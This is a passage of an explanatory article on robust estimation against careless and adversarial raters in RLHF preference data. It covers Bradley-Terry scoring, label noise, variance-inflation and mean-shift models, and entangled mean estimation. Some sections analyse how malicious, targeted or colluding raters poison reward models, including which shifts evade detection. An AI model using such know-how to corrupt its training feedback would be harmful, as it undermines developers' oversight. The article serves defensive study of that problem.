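# Robust estimation against unreliable and adversarial raters in human feedback

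## What problem do unreliable raters pose for learning from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, above all large language models, on people's judgments of their output. A developer shows a rater (a person or account that supplies ratings or comparisons) two responses to the same prompt, and the rater picks the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The developer uses a large collection of labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Many people supply the labels, often as paid contractors, and some of them click without reading, misunderstand the instructions or work against the project. Robust estimation is the part of statistics that deals with such contaminated data. It aims to produce an estimate close to what the sound data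 alone would have given, and the versions that matter for human feedback also estimate how reliable each source is.

According to Futurism, which cites internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., the data-labelling company Scale AI ran a programme for Google's AI systems between March 2023 and April 2024 that was supposed to be staffed by experts. Contractors flooded it with gibberish, false information and machine-generated text, and in many cases still got paid. They were producing written work rather than comparisons, but *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) attributes bad comparison data to similar causes: workers who know too little about the subject or who answer carelessly to maximise their earnings.

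### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has an unobserved score r, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The difference r_A − r_B is the margin, and its unit is log-odds. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 means that raters choose A about 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. To fit the model, a developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximising the log-likelihood

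Σ log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and the sum runs over all labels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that such data can only reveal differences: adding five points to every score leaves the likelihood as it was. In practice the scores come from a pretrained language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number.

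Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same labels and formula but no separate reward model. It replaces each score with a multiple of the log-ratio between the probabilities that the language model being trained and a fixed reference model assign to the response. Maximising the likelihood then trains the language model directly.

The likelihood also determines how strongly a single label affects the fit. The derivative of log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is 1 − σ(m), the probability the model gave to the option the rater rejected. If the model already favors one option by a margin of 3, a label that agrees has a gradient of about 0.05, while a label that disagrees has a gradient of about 0.95 in the opposite direction. A wrong label on a clear comparison therefore has about twenty times as much influence as a right one at that point in training.

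A label that favors the lower-scored response does not prove that a rater is bad, however, because the Bradley-Terry model itself produces such labels. When *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the model, 33.6% of them differed from the labels a noiseless rater would have given. The relation predicted by the paper's theory still held, with a slightly looser fit, and the paper hypothesizes that more samples are needed before the noise averages out. It is reasonable to hope that more samples will average out noise the model already includes, but bad raters add errors that the model does not include.

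### Which errors average out

Four patterns of bad rating matter here. A random rater chooses without regard to the responses. A position-biased rater favours responses in one position on the screen, such as the left. An inverted rater prefers the worse response, out of malice or because they misread the scale. A targeted rater is honest except on chosen topics. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of malicious rating, in which raters label hate speech or misinformation as desirable during the training of a content-moderation system, and the system learns to let it through.

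Suppose that honest raters choose A over B 80% of the time, and that a fifth of the labels come from other raters. As the number of labels grows, the share for A settles at a fixed value, and a reward model flexible enough to fit that share would learn the margin shown beside it.

| Source of the remaining fifth | Share of labels for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Honest raters | 80% | 1.39 |
| Random raters | 74% | 1.05 |
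| Raters who always pick the first response, order shuffled | 74% | 1.05 |
| Raters who always pick the first response, A always first | 84% | 1.66 |
| Raters who always pick the first response, B always first | 64% | 0.58 |
| Inverted raters | 68% | 0.75 |
| Targeted raters who always pick B on this topic | 64% | 0.58 |

More data reduces the scatter around these values but doesn't change the values. Random raters weaken the measured preference but don't reverse it, however many there are, as long as some honest labels remain. Position bias has the same effect if the developer shuffles the order of the responses. If one system's responses always appear on the left, the bias gives that system a constant advantage, and collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise without correcting it.

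Raters who invert their true preferences weaken the signal twice as much as raters who answer at random. If a share ε of the labels is inverted, the distance of the observed preference from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so inverting a fifth of the labels weakens the signal as much as randomizing two fifths. The two responses keep their order while ε is below one half and switch places above it. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, derives the same factor for a form of reinforcement learning that uses comparisons directly, and adds that the noise in each label does not shrink with the signal. At ε = 0.25 the signal halves, so the same precision requires roughly four times as many labels. In Yu's experiments, inverting labels at that rate made the method collapse when the inversions were independent of how close the comparisons were, but barely affected it when they were concentrated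 near ties.

Whether a weakened preference does harm depends on how the scores are used and how many labels are available. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model has to rank responses correctly but need not get the probabilities right. It also shows that, under its assumptions about imperfect raters, agreement with their labels carries over to agreement with the true order. Results with random labels are broadly consistent with this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on data with increasing shares of random labels, and measured how often they scored the better of two responses higher on the RewardBench benchmark, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy was 0.804 with a quarter of the labels random, 0.757 with half, 0.722 with three quarters and 0.532 with all of them. It fell more steeply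 on the benchmark's difficult chat comparisons, from 0.678 with a quarter of the labels random to 0.548 with three quarters.

*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) shows that random label flips leave the ranking of candidate models unchanged if the loss has a certain symmetry between the two labels, and that the pairwise logistic loss used in the Bradley-Terry likelihood lacks this symmetry. Under this loss, a model that orders every pair correctly by a very large margin incurs a very large loss on each flipped label. Its total loss can then exceed that of a model with small, arbitrary scores, so the fit may favour the second model.

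Errors from targeted raters, who mislabel only a chosen topic, do not average out. These raters label other topics as well as anyone else, but their errors on the chosen topic always have the same direction. The resulting bias depends on their share of the labels on that topic, which may be far larger than their share of the whole dataset. *Information filtering via Iterative Refinement*, a study of web rating systems by Laureti, Moret and colleagues, states that if raters' systematic errors do not cancel, a weighted average stays biased even with infinitely many raters and ratings.

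### Five raters and one answer

The statistical problem is easier to see with direct scores than with comparisons. Suppose five raters score the same answer 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 1.0. The mean is 5.84, more than a point below four of the five scores. The median, or middle value, is 7.0.

A residual is the difference between a report and the estimate. The residuals from the mean are 1.06, 1.16, 1.26, 1.36 and −4.84, and those from the median are −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and −6.0. A report's weight is its share in the estimate. The mean gives every rater a weight of one fifth, so the fifth rater can move it to any value by choosing an extreme enough score.

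The breakdown point measures this weakness as the smallest share of corrupted data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give it as 1/n for the mean of n observations, which approaches zero as n grows, and as about 50% for the median, the best possible value. With five raters, three would have to collude to move the median arbitrarily far. The idea applies imperfectly to preference labels because a rater can only choose A or B and can't give an extreme value. A bad rater's influence then depends on how many labels they give and which comparisons those labels cover.

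Computing the mean first and then removing raters far from it can fail. A common rule divides each observation's difference from the mean by the standard deviation and flags the observation as suspect if this ratio exceeds 2.5 in absolute value. The bad score inflates the standard deviation of the five scores to 2.71, so the fifth rater's ratio is only −1.79 and the rule flags nobody. Rousseeuw and Hubert get the same 1.79 from five length measurements, one of which has a misplaced decimal point. The values match because the ratio for five observations cannot exceed 4/√5, or about 1.79, in absolute value, however extreme the outlier. Statisticians use the term masking when bad observations escape detection because they distort the fit that should reveal them. The opposite mistake is swamping, in which good observations look bad. For example, a rule that flagged every score more than one point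 from the mean would flag all five raters, including the four sound ones.

Robust estimates of center and spread avoid both mistakes here. Rousseeuw and Hubert replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median distance from the median, which is 0.148 in this example. The fifth rater's standardized score is then about −40, and the other raters' scores are all between −1.4 and 1.4.

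Suppose now that the developer knows from earlier work how noisy each rater is. Four of them have a variance of 0.04, a typical error of 0.2 points, and the fifth has a variance of 9, a typical error of 3 points. The best weighted average then uses inverse-variance weights:

estimate = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/σ_i²

where x_i is the score from rater i and σ_i² that rater's variance. The four careful raters get 25 each and the fifth gets 0.11. The estimate is 7.04, and the fifth rater's share in it is about a tenth of one per cent. Laureti and colleagues note that these weights minimise the expected squared error when raters are independent and have no systematic error, and that the error then equals 1/Σ(1/σ_i²). In the example the typical error of the estimate is 0.10, against 0.61 for the plain mean. No rater has to leave the dataset for this to work.

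Nobody knows the variances in advance, so a developer has to judge reliability from the residuals. But the residuals depend on the estimate, and the estimate depends on weights that are based on reliability. This circularity can also distort how reliable the sound raters appear. The scores 6.9 and 7.2 are equally far from 7.05, the average of the four raters who agree. Against the contaminated mean of 5.84, the rater who gave 6.9 looks more reliable than the one who gave 7.2, only because the bad rater pulled the mean down.

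A natural response is to alternate between estimating the true scores and estimating each rater's reliability. *Iterative Filtering for a Dynamical Reputation System* (2007) computes each rater's reliability from the distance between that rater's scores and the current estimates, recomputes the estimates with the new weights, and repeats. This assumes that the first estimate is closer to the truth than to the error. If three of the five raters had given 1.0 and the other two 7.0 and 7.1, the first average would be 3.42, which is closer to the three, so the reweighting would favour them. We cannot tell from the five scores alone whether the three are wrong or honestly disagree with the other two. Excluding raters can also change the result. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority's verdict on harm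 flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### The reliability of a rater and of a label

Reliability can be a property of a rater or of a single label, and estimating each requires different data. Estimating a rater's reliability requires a dataset that records who supplied each label. Some platforms test workers on questions with known answers, but Shejole and colleagues observe that such questions are often unavailable and that asking them costs money.

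If several raters judge the same pair of responses, each rater can be compared with the verdict the group supports. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate a three-by-three table for each rater, giving the probability of each answer (A, B or a tie) for each possible true preference. They object to the usual practice of reducing votes to a single winner, because a three-to-two split then trains the model in exactly the same way as a unanimous vote of five.

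Shejole and colleagues estimate rater reliability without requiring repeated labels of the same pair. The comparisons need only have items in common, so that one rater's choice between A and B bears on another's choice between B and C. The approach still needs enough labels per person. In one simulation, they spread 25,000 comparisons over increasing numbers of workers, from 500 to 8,000, so that the average fell from 50 comparisons each to about three, and every method they tested got worse. Language-model data adds another difficulty because most responses appear in very few comparisons. The overlap then has to come from the reward model, whose parameters link the scores of different responses.

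Bukharin and colleagues model each label separately and need neither rater identifiers nor repeated labels. Their method gives every label its own correction term and assumes that only a few labels need one. A label is suspect when it conflicts with the margin that the reward model has learned from all the others. This is circular again, because bad labels can distort the reward model used to detect them, and the method has no record of each rater's other labels to help.

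That record is of limited use against a rater who cheats selectively. Laureti and colleagues analyse a cheater who rates M objects, all honestly except one, whose score the cheater raises by Δ. This adds only Δ²/M to the cheater's estimated variance. With 100 objects and a rise of 5 points, the addition is 0.25. If the rater's honest variance is 1, the inverse-variance weight falls by a fifth, so the false score keeps most of its influence.

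## How does inflating a rater's variance reduce their influence?

The variance-inflation model estimates each rater's unknown variance together with the true score. Rater i's score for an answer is

y_i = μ + e_i

where μ is the true score and e_i is a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance s²v_i. The constant s is the typical error of a sound rater, and v_i is rater i's inflation factor. Sound raters have v_i = 1 and suspect raters have a larger value. Values below 1 are not allowed. The model also assumes that every rater, however careless, is centred on the truth.

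The most probable values of μ and the inflation factors minimise the negative log-likelihood, which apart from constants is

Σ [ ½ log v_i + (y_i − μ)² / (2s²v_i) ]

A larger v_i shrinks the second term, because a big error is less surprising from a noisy rater. But it raises the first term, because a wider distribution gives a lower probability to each score near its centre.

Now fix μ for a moment and write r_i for the residual y_i − μ. The derivative with respect to v_i is 1/(2v_i) − r_i²/(2s²v_i²), which equals zero at v_i = r_i²/s². If that value is below 1, the constraint keeps v_i at 1. The solution is therefore

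v_i = max(1, r_i²/s²)

With the factors fixed instead, the best μ is a weighted average of the scores, and each rater's weight (relative to a sound rater) is 1/v_i:

w_i = min(1, s²/r_i²)

A rater within s of the estimate keeps full weight, a rater 2s away keeps a quarter, and a rater 10s away keeps a hundredth. The algorithm alternates between the two steps until the estimate stops changing, and neither step can raise the total loss.

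### A loss that flattens out

Substituting the solution for v_i back into the sum removes the inflation factors and leaves a loss that depends only on the residual:

- r²/(2s²) if |r| ≤ s
- log(|r|/s) + ½ if |r| > s

The slope of this loss measures how strongly a score influences the estimate. The slope grows in proportion to the residual until |r| = s, where it reaches 1/s, and then falls as 1/|r|. Statisticians call such an estimator redescending because an observation's influence returns towards zero as the observation becomes more extreme.

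With s = 0.5, the updates for the five raters who scored an answer 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 1.0 start from the mean of 5.84. The first four raters get weights between 0.14 and 0.22 and the fifth gets 0.011, which gives a new estimate of 6.94. The first four scores are now within 0.5 of the estimate, so those raters' weights rise to 1, while the fifth rater's weight drops to 0.007. The updates then converge at 7.04. The fifth rater's share of the final average is about 0.2%, and the estimated standard deviation for that rater is 6.04, equal to the size of the residual.

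The score of 1.0 lowers the estimate by only 0.01 from 7.05, the average of the other four scores. A fifth rater who wanted to lower the estimate as much as possible would do better with a more moderate score of about 6.4, which is about the lowest that still receives full weight and lowers the estimate by 0.125.

The updates can also settle near the bad rater's score. If they start at 1.0 instead of at the mean, the fifth rater has a residual of zero and a weight of 1, while the other four have weights of about 0.007 each. The next estimate is 1.16, and the algorithm then stops at 1.17. Every start between 1.0 and about 2.21 ends at 1.17, and every start from there up to 7.2 ends at 7.04.

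This second minimum exists because the logarithmic part of the loss is so flat. At 1.17, the four sound raters are almost six points away, and each pulls on the estimate with a force of only about 0.17. Their combined pull of 0.68 balances that of the fifth rater, who is 0.17 away. If the estimate moved up a little, the fifth rater's pull would increase faster than theirs. It could reach 2 before it began to fall, which is more than the four distant raters can overcome.

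In this example a developer can recognise the wrong answer by comparing the losses, which are 3.1 at 7.04 and 11.9 at 1.17, or avoid it by starting from the median. Neither precaution helps if most of the raters are wrong in the same way, since the lower minimum is then the false one. Raising s to 3 leaves only one minimum, but the estimate is 6.65 because the fifth rater keeps much more weight. The Huber loss, which belongs to the mean-shift model, avoids the second minimum because it grows linearly instead of logarithmically.

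### One factor for all of a rater's scores

If raters score many answers, the model can give each rater j a single inflation factor. For n_j scores with residuals r_ij, the terms that contain v_j are

(n_j/2) log v_j + Σ r_ij² / (2s²v_j)

and the solution is v_j = max(1, mean squared residual / s²). The rater's weight now reflects a whole record, so a single lucky or unlucky score matters less.

The drawback of a shared inflation factor is that it gives a rater's good and bad scores the same weight. Suppose a rater scores 20 answers and misses the truth by 0.3 on 19 of them and by 6 on the last. With s = 0.5, the mean squared residual is 1.89, the inflation factor is 7.5, and every score gets a weight of 0.13. With a separate factor for each score, the 19 good scores would keep full weight and the bad one would get 0.007. The shared factor removes most of the good scores' weight and gives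 the bad score about 19 times as much weight as a separate factor would. Both versions need a numerical residual to square, and a choice between two responses doesn't provide one, so preference labels require a different treatment.

### Why the variance needs a floor

Requiring v_i to be at least 1 also keeps the likelihood bounded. Suppose the algorithm could choose any positive variance, and set μ to the fifth rater's score of 1.0. That rater's residual would be zero, so their squared-error term would be zero at any variance. As their v_i shrank towards zero, ½ log v_i would fall without limit while the other four raters' terms stayed finite, so the likelihood would grow without limit. The same would happen if μ were set to any of the other four scores. The algorithm could then base its estimate entirely on one rater.

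Fitting s by the same maximisation brings the problem back, because the algorithm can push the floor, s², to zero. A developer has to take s from other data, estimate it by a separate robust method, or restrict it.

Khosoussi and Shames (2025) encounter the same problem in robotics in *Joint State and Noise Covariance Estimation*. A robot has to infer its position and a map of its surroundings, together called the state, from sensors of unknown accuracy. Each measurement may consist of several numbers, so the unknown is a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. They prove that the joint likelihood is unbounded if the residuals' covariance matrix is singular, meaning that the measurements show no error in some direction. This can happen when there are fewer measurements than dimensions, or when a candidate state reproduces the measurements exactly.

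They offer two remedies. The first is to put limits on the variance in every direction. For a single variance, the solution is the mean squared residual, moved to the nearest limit if it falls outside the range. The rule max(1, r²/s²) is a special case with a lower limit of s² and no upper limit.

Their other remedy is a prior on the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. With the settings they propose, the estimate for a single variance becomes

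(mean squared residual + w σ₀²) / (1 + w)

where σ₀² is a prior guess and w is its weight relative to the data. If σ₀² = 0.25 and w = 0.5, a rater who matches the estimate perfectly gets a variance of 0.083 instead of zero. A prior also lets a developer use earlier knowledge of a rater, such as results on questions with known answers.

### Which part of the problem is convex

A convex problem has no local minimum that is worse than the global one, so an algorithm can't get stuck as it did at 1.17. Khosoussi and Shames describe a convex structure in joint estimation, but it covers only half of the task. With the state x held fixed, they minimise

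−log det P + trace(M(x) P)

over the precision matrix P, where M(x) combines the squared residuals with the prior. This inner problem is convex and has at most one solution, for which they give a formula. The problem of finding x and P together is not convex, and they note that this remains true even when the measurements are linear in x.

For a rater with a single score, the loss is −½ log p + p r²/(2s²), where p = 1/v. With the residual fixed, this loss is convex in p, but as a function of v it is convex only up to v = 2r²/s². When μ can also vary, the product of p and the squared residual means the loss is not jointly convex in p and μ wherever the squared residual exceeds half of the assumed variance, as it does for a suspect rater.

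Khosoussi and Shames therefore alternate between the two steps, as in the five-rater example. They prove that under certain conditions the procedure approaches a local minimum, but they don't establish which one. In a simulation they estimated 20 unknowns from 50 linear measurements of five numbers each, without a prior and with one covariance matrix for all the measurements. At low noise the estimates of the unknowns were as accurate as when the algorithm was given the true covariance matrix, but they became less accurate by comparison as the noise increased.

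This is encouraging for raters with long records, since the simulation had 250 numbers to estimate 20 unknowns and the 15 distinct entries of a covariance matrix. Five raters who give one score each supply only five numbers to estimate one true score and five variances. Khosoussi and Shames also allow several types of measurement, each with its own covariance matrix, which splits the inner problem into independent parts. Treating each rater as a type of measurement gives the version with one factor per rater.

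### Noisy raters and shifted raters in the same data

The alternative to variance inflation is the mean-shift model, in which each suspect score differs from the truth by its own unknown amount. If only the fifth rater is suspect, this shift accounts for all of that rater's disagreement with the others, so the estimate is 7.05, the average of the other four scores. Variance inflation gives 7.04, so the two models give nearly the same estimate when there is a single gross error.

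Lehmann, Lösler and Neitzel (2020), in *Mean Shift versus Variance Inflation Approach for Outlier Detection*, compare the models in geodesy, the science of measuring the Earth. They name some observations as suspects in advance and test whether a model with extra parameters for them fits significantly better. For repeated measurements of one quantity with a single suspect, they prove that the two tests are equivalent. They also derive a formula for the variance-inflation estimate:

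μ = (y₁ + W)/2 ± √((y₁ − W)²/4 − σ_W²)

where y₁ is the suspect score, W is the weighted average of the others, σ_W² is the variance of W, and the sign is the one that brings μ closer to W. The five-rater example has W = 7.05 and σ_W = 0.25, and the formula gives 7.04, as the updates did. If the suspect score is less than 2σ_W from W, there is no solution and the test accepts the score as sound.

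With two suspects, the mean-shift test did better than the variance-inflation test, even on data generated by inflating variances. When Lehmann and colleagues multiplied both suspects' variances by five, the mean-shift test detected a problem in 55% of simulations and the variance-inflation test in 49%. They suggest that the variance-inflation test may do worse because its likelihood often has no local maximum, which happened in 14% of these simulations.

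They then asked how often each method picked out the right two observations from ten.

| How the two bad observations arose | Mean-shift test | Variance-inflation test |
|---|---|---|
| Variance multiplied by 5 | 18.5% | 18.0% |
| Shifted by 3 standard deviations | 68.3% | 65.2% |
| Shifted by 5 standard deviations | 98.5% | 98.4% |

The kind of error made far more difference than the choice of test. An observation with an inflated variance often falls close to the truth by chance, which makes it indistinguishable from a good one. Lehmann and colleagues recommend the mean-shift model for detecting outliers, though they add that variance inflation may have advantages in cases they did not study. They don't measure the accuracy of the resulting estimate. Their likelihood also doesn't include the constraint v_i ≥ 1, and they instead discard unsuitable solutions afterwards. Including the constraint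 in the loss guarantees that a minimum exists, though it may not be unique.

A dataset may contain both careless raters and raters with a consistent error. Insolia, Chiaromonte and Riani (2021), in *A robust estimation approach for mean-shift and variance-inflation outliers*, handle both kinds of error together in linear regression, which predicts a response from other variables. They remove mean-shifted observations and keep variance-inflated ones at reduced weight. Insolia's doctoral thesis (2022), *Approaches for Outlier Detection in Sparse High-Dimensional Regression Models*, gives a full account of the method.

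The method first uses a highly robust estimator to find a small set of observations that probably contains no outliers. It fits the regression to this set, adds the observation closest to the fit, and repeats, so the most extreme observations come in last. At each step, it tests the next residual against what clean data would produce. After a first, weak signal from this test, the method treats the observations that follow as variance-inflated and estimates a weight for each by restricted maximum likelihood, a version of maximum likelihood that corrects for the number of regression coefficients. After a second, stronger signal, it treats the remaining observations as mean-shifted and gives them a weight of zero.

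This sorting assumes that fewer than half of the observations are contaminated and that mean-shifted observations have larger residuals than variance-inflated ones. Insolia acknowledges that the second assumption may not suit every application. It suits human feedback poorly, because a manipulator can choose a small shift. The method would then keep the manipulated scores at partial or even full weight while removing honest but very noisy raters.

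In the simulations, the true regression had one predictor. Variance-inflated observations had ten times the normal variance, and mean-shifted ones had errors and predictor values displaced in opposite directions. On clean data, the method found no sign of contamination and gave the same result as ordinary least squares. When an eighth of the observations were variance-inflated and another eighth were mean-shifted, ordinary least squares broke down. The new method came close to the best performer, the MM-estimator, an established robust method that reduces weights smoothly without sorting outliers into kinds. Sorting therefore didn't improve accuracy at this level of contamination, but a developer can use it to identify which observations to discard and which to keep.

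### How many good raters are enough

Theoretical computer scientists call the variance-inflation model entangled mean estimation. Each of n raters gives one score, drawn from a normal distribution. All raters share the same mean, but each has their own unknown variance. Chierichetti, Dasgupta, Kumar and Lattanzi introduced the problem in 2014. Their example was a product rated by users who know different amounts about it, according to *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025).

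The 2014 work showed that the best possible error can be much larger when the variances are unknown than when they are known and used for inverse-variance weights. It also gave an estimator whose error, ignoring logarithmic factors, is at most about √n times the standard deviation of the (log n)th most accurate rater. *Estimating location parameters in entangled single-sample distributions* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) extended the analysis to any error distribution that is symmetric and has a single peak at the truth. Its estimator uses the median to narrow the search and then looks for a short interval that contains many scores.

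Liang and Yuan (2020), in *Learning Entangled Single-Sample Gaussians in the Subset-of-Signals Model*, simplified the question. Suppose that m of the n raters are good, with a standard deviation of at most 1, and that the others may have any variance. Nobody knows which raters are the good ones. They proved that, in the worst case and up to constant factors, no estimator can have an error smaller than

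- (n/m⁴)^(1/2) if m is between about log n and n^(1/4)
- (n/m⁴)^(1/6) if m is larger than n^(1/4), up to just short of n

Compton and Valiant (2023) then found an efficient algorithm that achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors, in *Near-Optimal Mean Estimation with Unknown, Heteroskedastic Variances*. Its error goes to zero as n grows if slightly more than n^(1/4) raters are good, whereas earlier methods needed about n^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the formulas give the following errors for 10,000 raters.

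| Good raters | Variances known | Best rate by 2020 | Compton and Valiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The figures indicate how the error scales but don't predict it for a particular dataset. They show that estimation can work even when good raters are a small minority. This is consistent with the median's 50% breakdown point, which allows bad scores to be anywhere, because this model requires them to scatter symmetrically around the truth.

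Suppose the true score is 7 on an unlimited scale, 1,000 good raters have a standard deviation of 1, and 9,000 bad raters have a standard deviation of 30. About 680 good scores and 240 bad ones fall between 6 and 8. About 235 scores, nearly all bad, fall between 0 and 2. The good scores form a visible cluster because the bad ones are spread so thinly.

The median makes little use of this cluster because it depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it. Chance alone produces an imbalance of about √n among the bad raters, and if the good raters number far fewer than √n, they can't correct it. A simple search for the interval containing the most scores finds the cluster but locates its centre imprecisely, since moving the interval slightly hardly changes the count. Compton and Valiant instead look for a point with about equally many scores just to its left and just to its right, where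 a small move in either direction upsets the balance. They repeat this test at many interval widths and combine the results.

Extremely noisy raters can do less damage than moderately noisy ones. *An Empirical Bayes Perspective on Heteroskedastic Mean Estimation* (Han, Shetty and Shkrob, 2026) considers a case with only a few good raters, roughly a power of log n, while all the others have a standard deviation of n^α. For α below 1, the error bound grows as n^(α−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. At α = 1 or above, it drops to a constant, because so few of the noisy raters' scores land near the truth that the good raters' scores stand out again.

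Han and colleagues also return to maximum likelihood. Estimating every variance separately means fitting n + 1 unknowns to n scores, so they instead estimate the distribution of variances across raters, choosing the mean and the distribution that together make the scores most probable. Their estimator matches the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors and doesn't require the number of good raters as an input. In simulations where the standard deviation was 1 for 1% of the scores and 30 for the rest, it did almost as well as an estimator given this distribution.

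This likelihood is hard to maximize for the same reasons as the simpler one. Finding the distribution is a convex problem when the mean is fixed, but finding both together isn't. The likelihood is also unbounded if a variance can be zero, so the theory requires a positive lower limit. Han and colleagues start from the median and alternate between estimating the distribution and estimating the mean. They report good results in practice, even without enforcing the limit, but have no guarantee that the algorithm finds the global maximum.

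### More than one score per rater

The problem is much easier when each rater scores several items and is equally noisy on all of them. Formally, each rater scores the same d items and has one variance for all d errors. The 2014 work showed that about log n items are enough to come close to the error achievable with known variances. Compton and Valiant reduced this to two. The second score adds information about the rater's noise, because a very noisy rater is unlikely to give two scores that both lie near the centre of their clusters.

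This advantage depends on each rater having the same variance on every item. Diakonikolas and colleagues let a rater's noise differ between items and require only that the good raters be accurate on all of them. The best possible error is then, up to logarithmic factors, the one-item error plus √(d/m), the error that m good raters alone would produce. The first term arises because we don't know which raters are good, and extra items no longer remove it. This harder case includes raters who are careful about some topics and careless about others.

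Reward models add a complication because they estimate many parameters instead of a few means. *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (2026) extends the lower bound to linear regression with d coefficients. The rate then changes at about d^(3/4) n^(1/4) good observations instead of n^(1/4), so larger models need more good data. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, theory for methods like that of Han and colleagues is still largely limited to a single mean, and extending it to other models is an open question.

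### When bad raters are biased

All of these results assume that bad raters' scores are centred on the truth. Liang and Yuan call their model semi-adversarial because an adversary can choose how noisy each bad rater is, but the scores are then drawn at random. They contrast it with the fully adversarial model, in which the adversary alters the data directly. If the adversary controls a fixed share of the data in this way, no estimator's error can go to zero, however many observations there are.

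In the example with 10,000 raters, suppose 1,200 of the bad raters collude to give scores around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the other 7,800 remain noisy and centred on 7. The interval from 0 to 2 then contains about 1,020 scores, and the interval from 6 to 8 contains about 890. A method that looks for the tightest cluster will choose the false one. The colluding raters are only 12% of all raters, but they outnumber the good ones, and there is no basis in the scores alone for preferring the smaller group.

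A small bias can go uncorrected even without competing clusters of this kind. Suppose that 70% of raters report the true score exactly, that 30% report it 0.4 too low, and that s = 0.5. The estimate is then 0.12 too low. Every residual is smaller than s, so all the weights stay at 1 and the variance-inflation model doesn't correct the bias. Adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change this.

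## What changes if a bad rating is modelled as shifted instead of noisy?

The mean-shift model allows a bad rating to be systematically wrong, which the variance-inflation model rules out. It describes rating i as

y_i = x_i'b + g_i + e_i

where x_i lists the known features of the item, b holds the unknown coefficients, and x_i'b is the item's true score. The noise e_i has mean zero and the same variance for everyone. The shift g_i is zero for a sound rating and can take any value for a bad one. If all the raters score the same answer, x_i'b is just the single unknown μ.

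The model needs a further restriction because n ratings are too few to determine n shifts as well as the coefficients. *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression* (She and Owen, 2010) notes that setting every shift equal to its rating would fit the data perfectly but give a meaningless estimate of b, so it assumes that most shifts are zero.

### From a count to a penalty

The most direct way to impose this assumption is to charge a fixed price κ for every non-zero shift and minimise

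½ Σ (y_i − x_i'b − g_i)² + κ × (number of non-zero g_i)

The penalty for a nonzero shift doesn't depend on its size, so the best nonzero shift is the whole residual, which removes the rating from the fit. Fitting the model therefore means choosing which ratings to discard. This is easy when there is only a single true score to estimate, because the best ratings to keep are always next to each other when sorted. With many coefficients, there is no such ordering to use, and there are more than 10 billion ways to discard 10 ratings out of 50. *From Sparse Signals to Sparse Residuals for Robust Sensing* (Kekatos and Giannakis, 2010) proves that a closely related problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time.

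The convex relaxation replaces the count with the sizes of the shifts:

½ Σ (y_i − x_i'b − g_i)² + λ Σ |g_i|

The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a shift is nonzero, while the absolute value rises gradually. Between −1 and 1, the absolute value is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count. The new objective is convex in the coefficients and the shifts together, so it has no false minimum like the one at 1.17 in the variance-inflation example. However, the penalty now grows with the size of a shift, so the fit makes every shift somewhat too small.

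### Eliminating the shifts

Hold b fixed and write r for a residual y − x'b. Each shift can then be found separately by minimising ½(r − g)² + λ|g|. For positive g, the slope of this expression is g − r + λ, which is zero at g = r − λ. That solution is positive only if r exceeds λ. By symmetry, the solution is g = r + λ if r is below −λ. If the residual lies between −λ and λ, moving g away from zero adds more penalty than it saves in squared error, so g stays at zero. Together these give

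g = sign(r) × max(|r| − λ, 0)

This rule is called soft thresholding. It sets small residuals to zero and moves large ones towards zero by λ.

Substituting the rule into the objective removes the shifts. If |r| ≤ λ, there is no shift and the loss is r²/2. If |r| > λ, the shift leaves a remainder of exactly λ, which costs λ²/2, and the penalty costs λ(|r| − λ). The loss for one rating is therefore

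- r²/2 if |r| ≤ λ
- λ|r| − λ²/2 if |r| > λ

This is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. Minimising it gives the same coefficients as fitting the penalised mean-shift model. She and Owen prove that this also holds when the common noise level has to be estimated. *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (2012) points out that a developer can therefore use existing knowledge of robust statistics to set the penalty. Yu and Yao (2017), in *Robust linear regression*, describe Huber's estimator as a special case of a wider class, in which other penalties on the shifts produce other estimators.

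### The five raters again

She and Owen fit the model by alternating two steps. They subtract the current shifts from the ratings and fit b by ordinary least squares, then apply soft thresholding to the new residuals.

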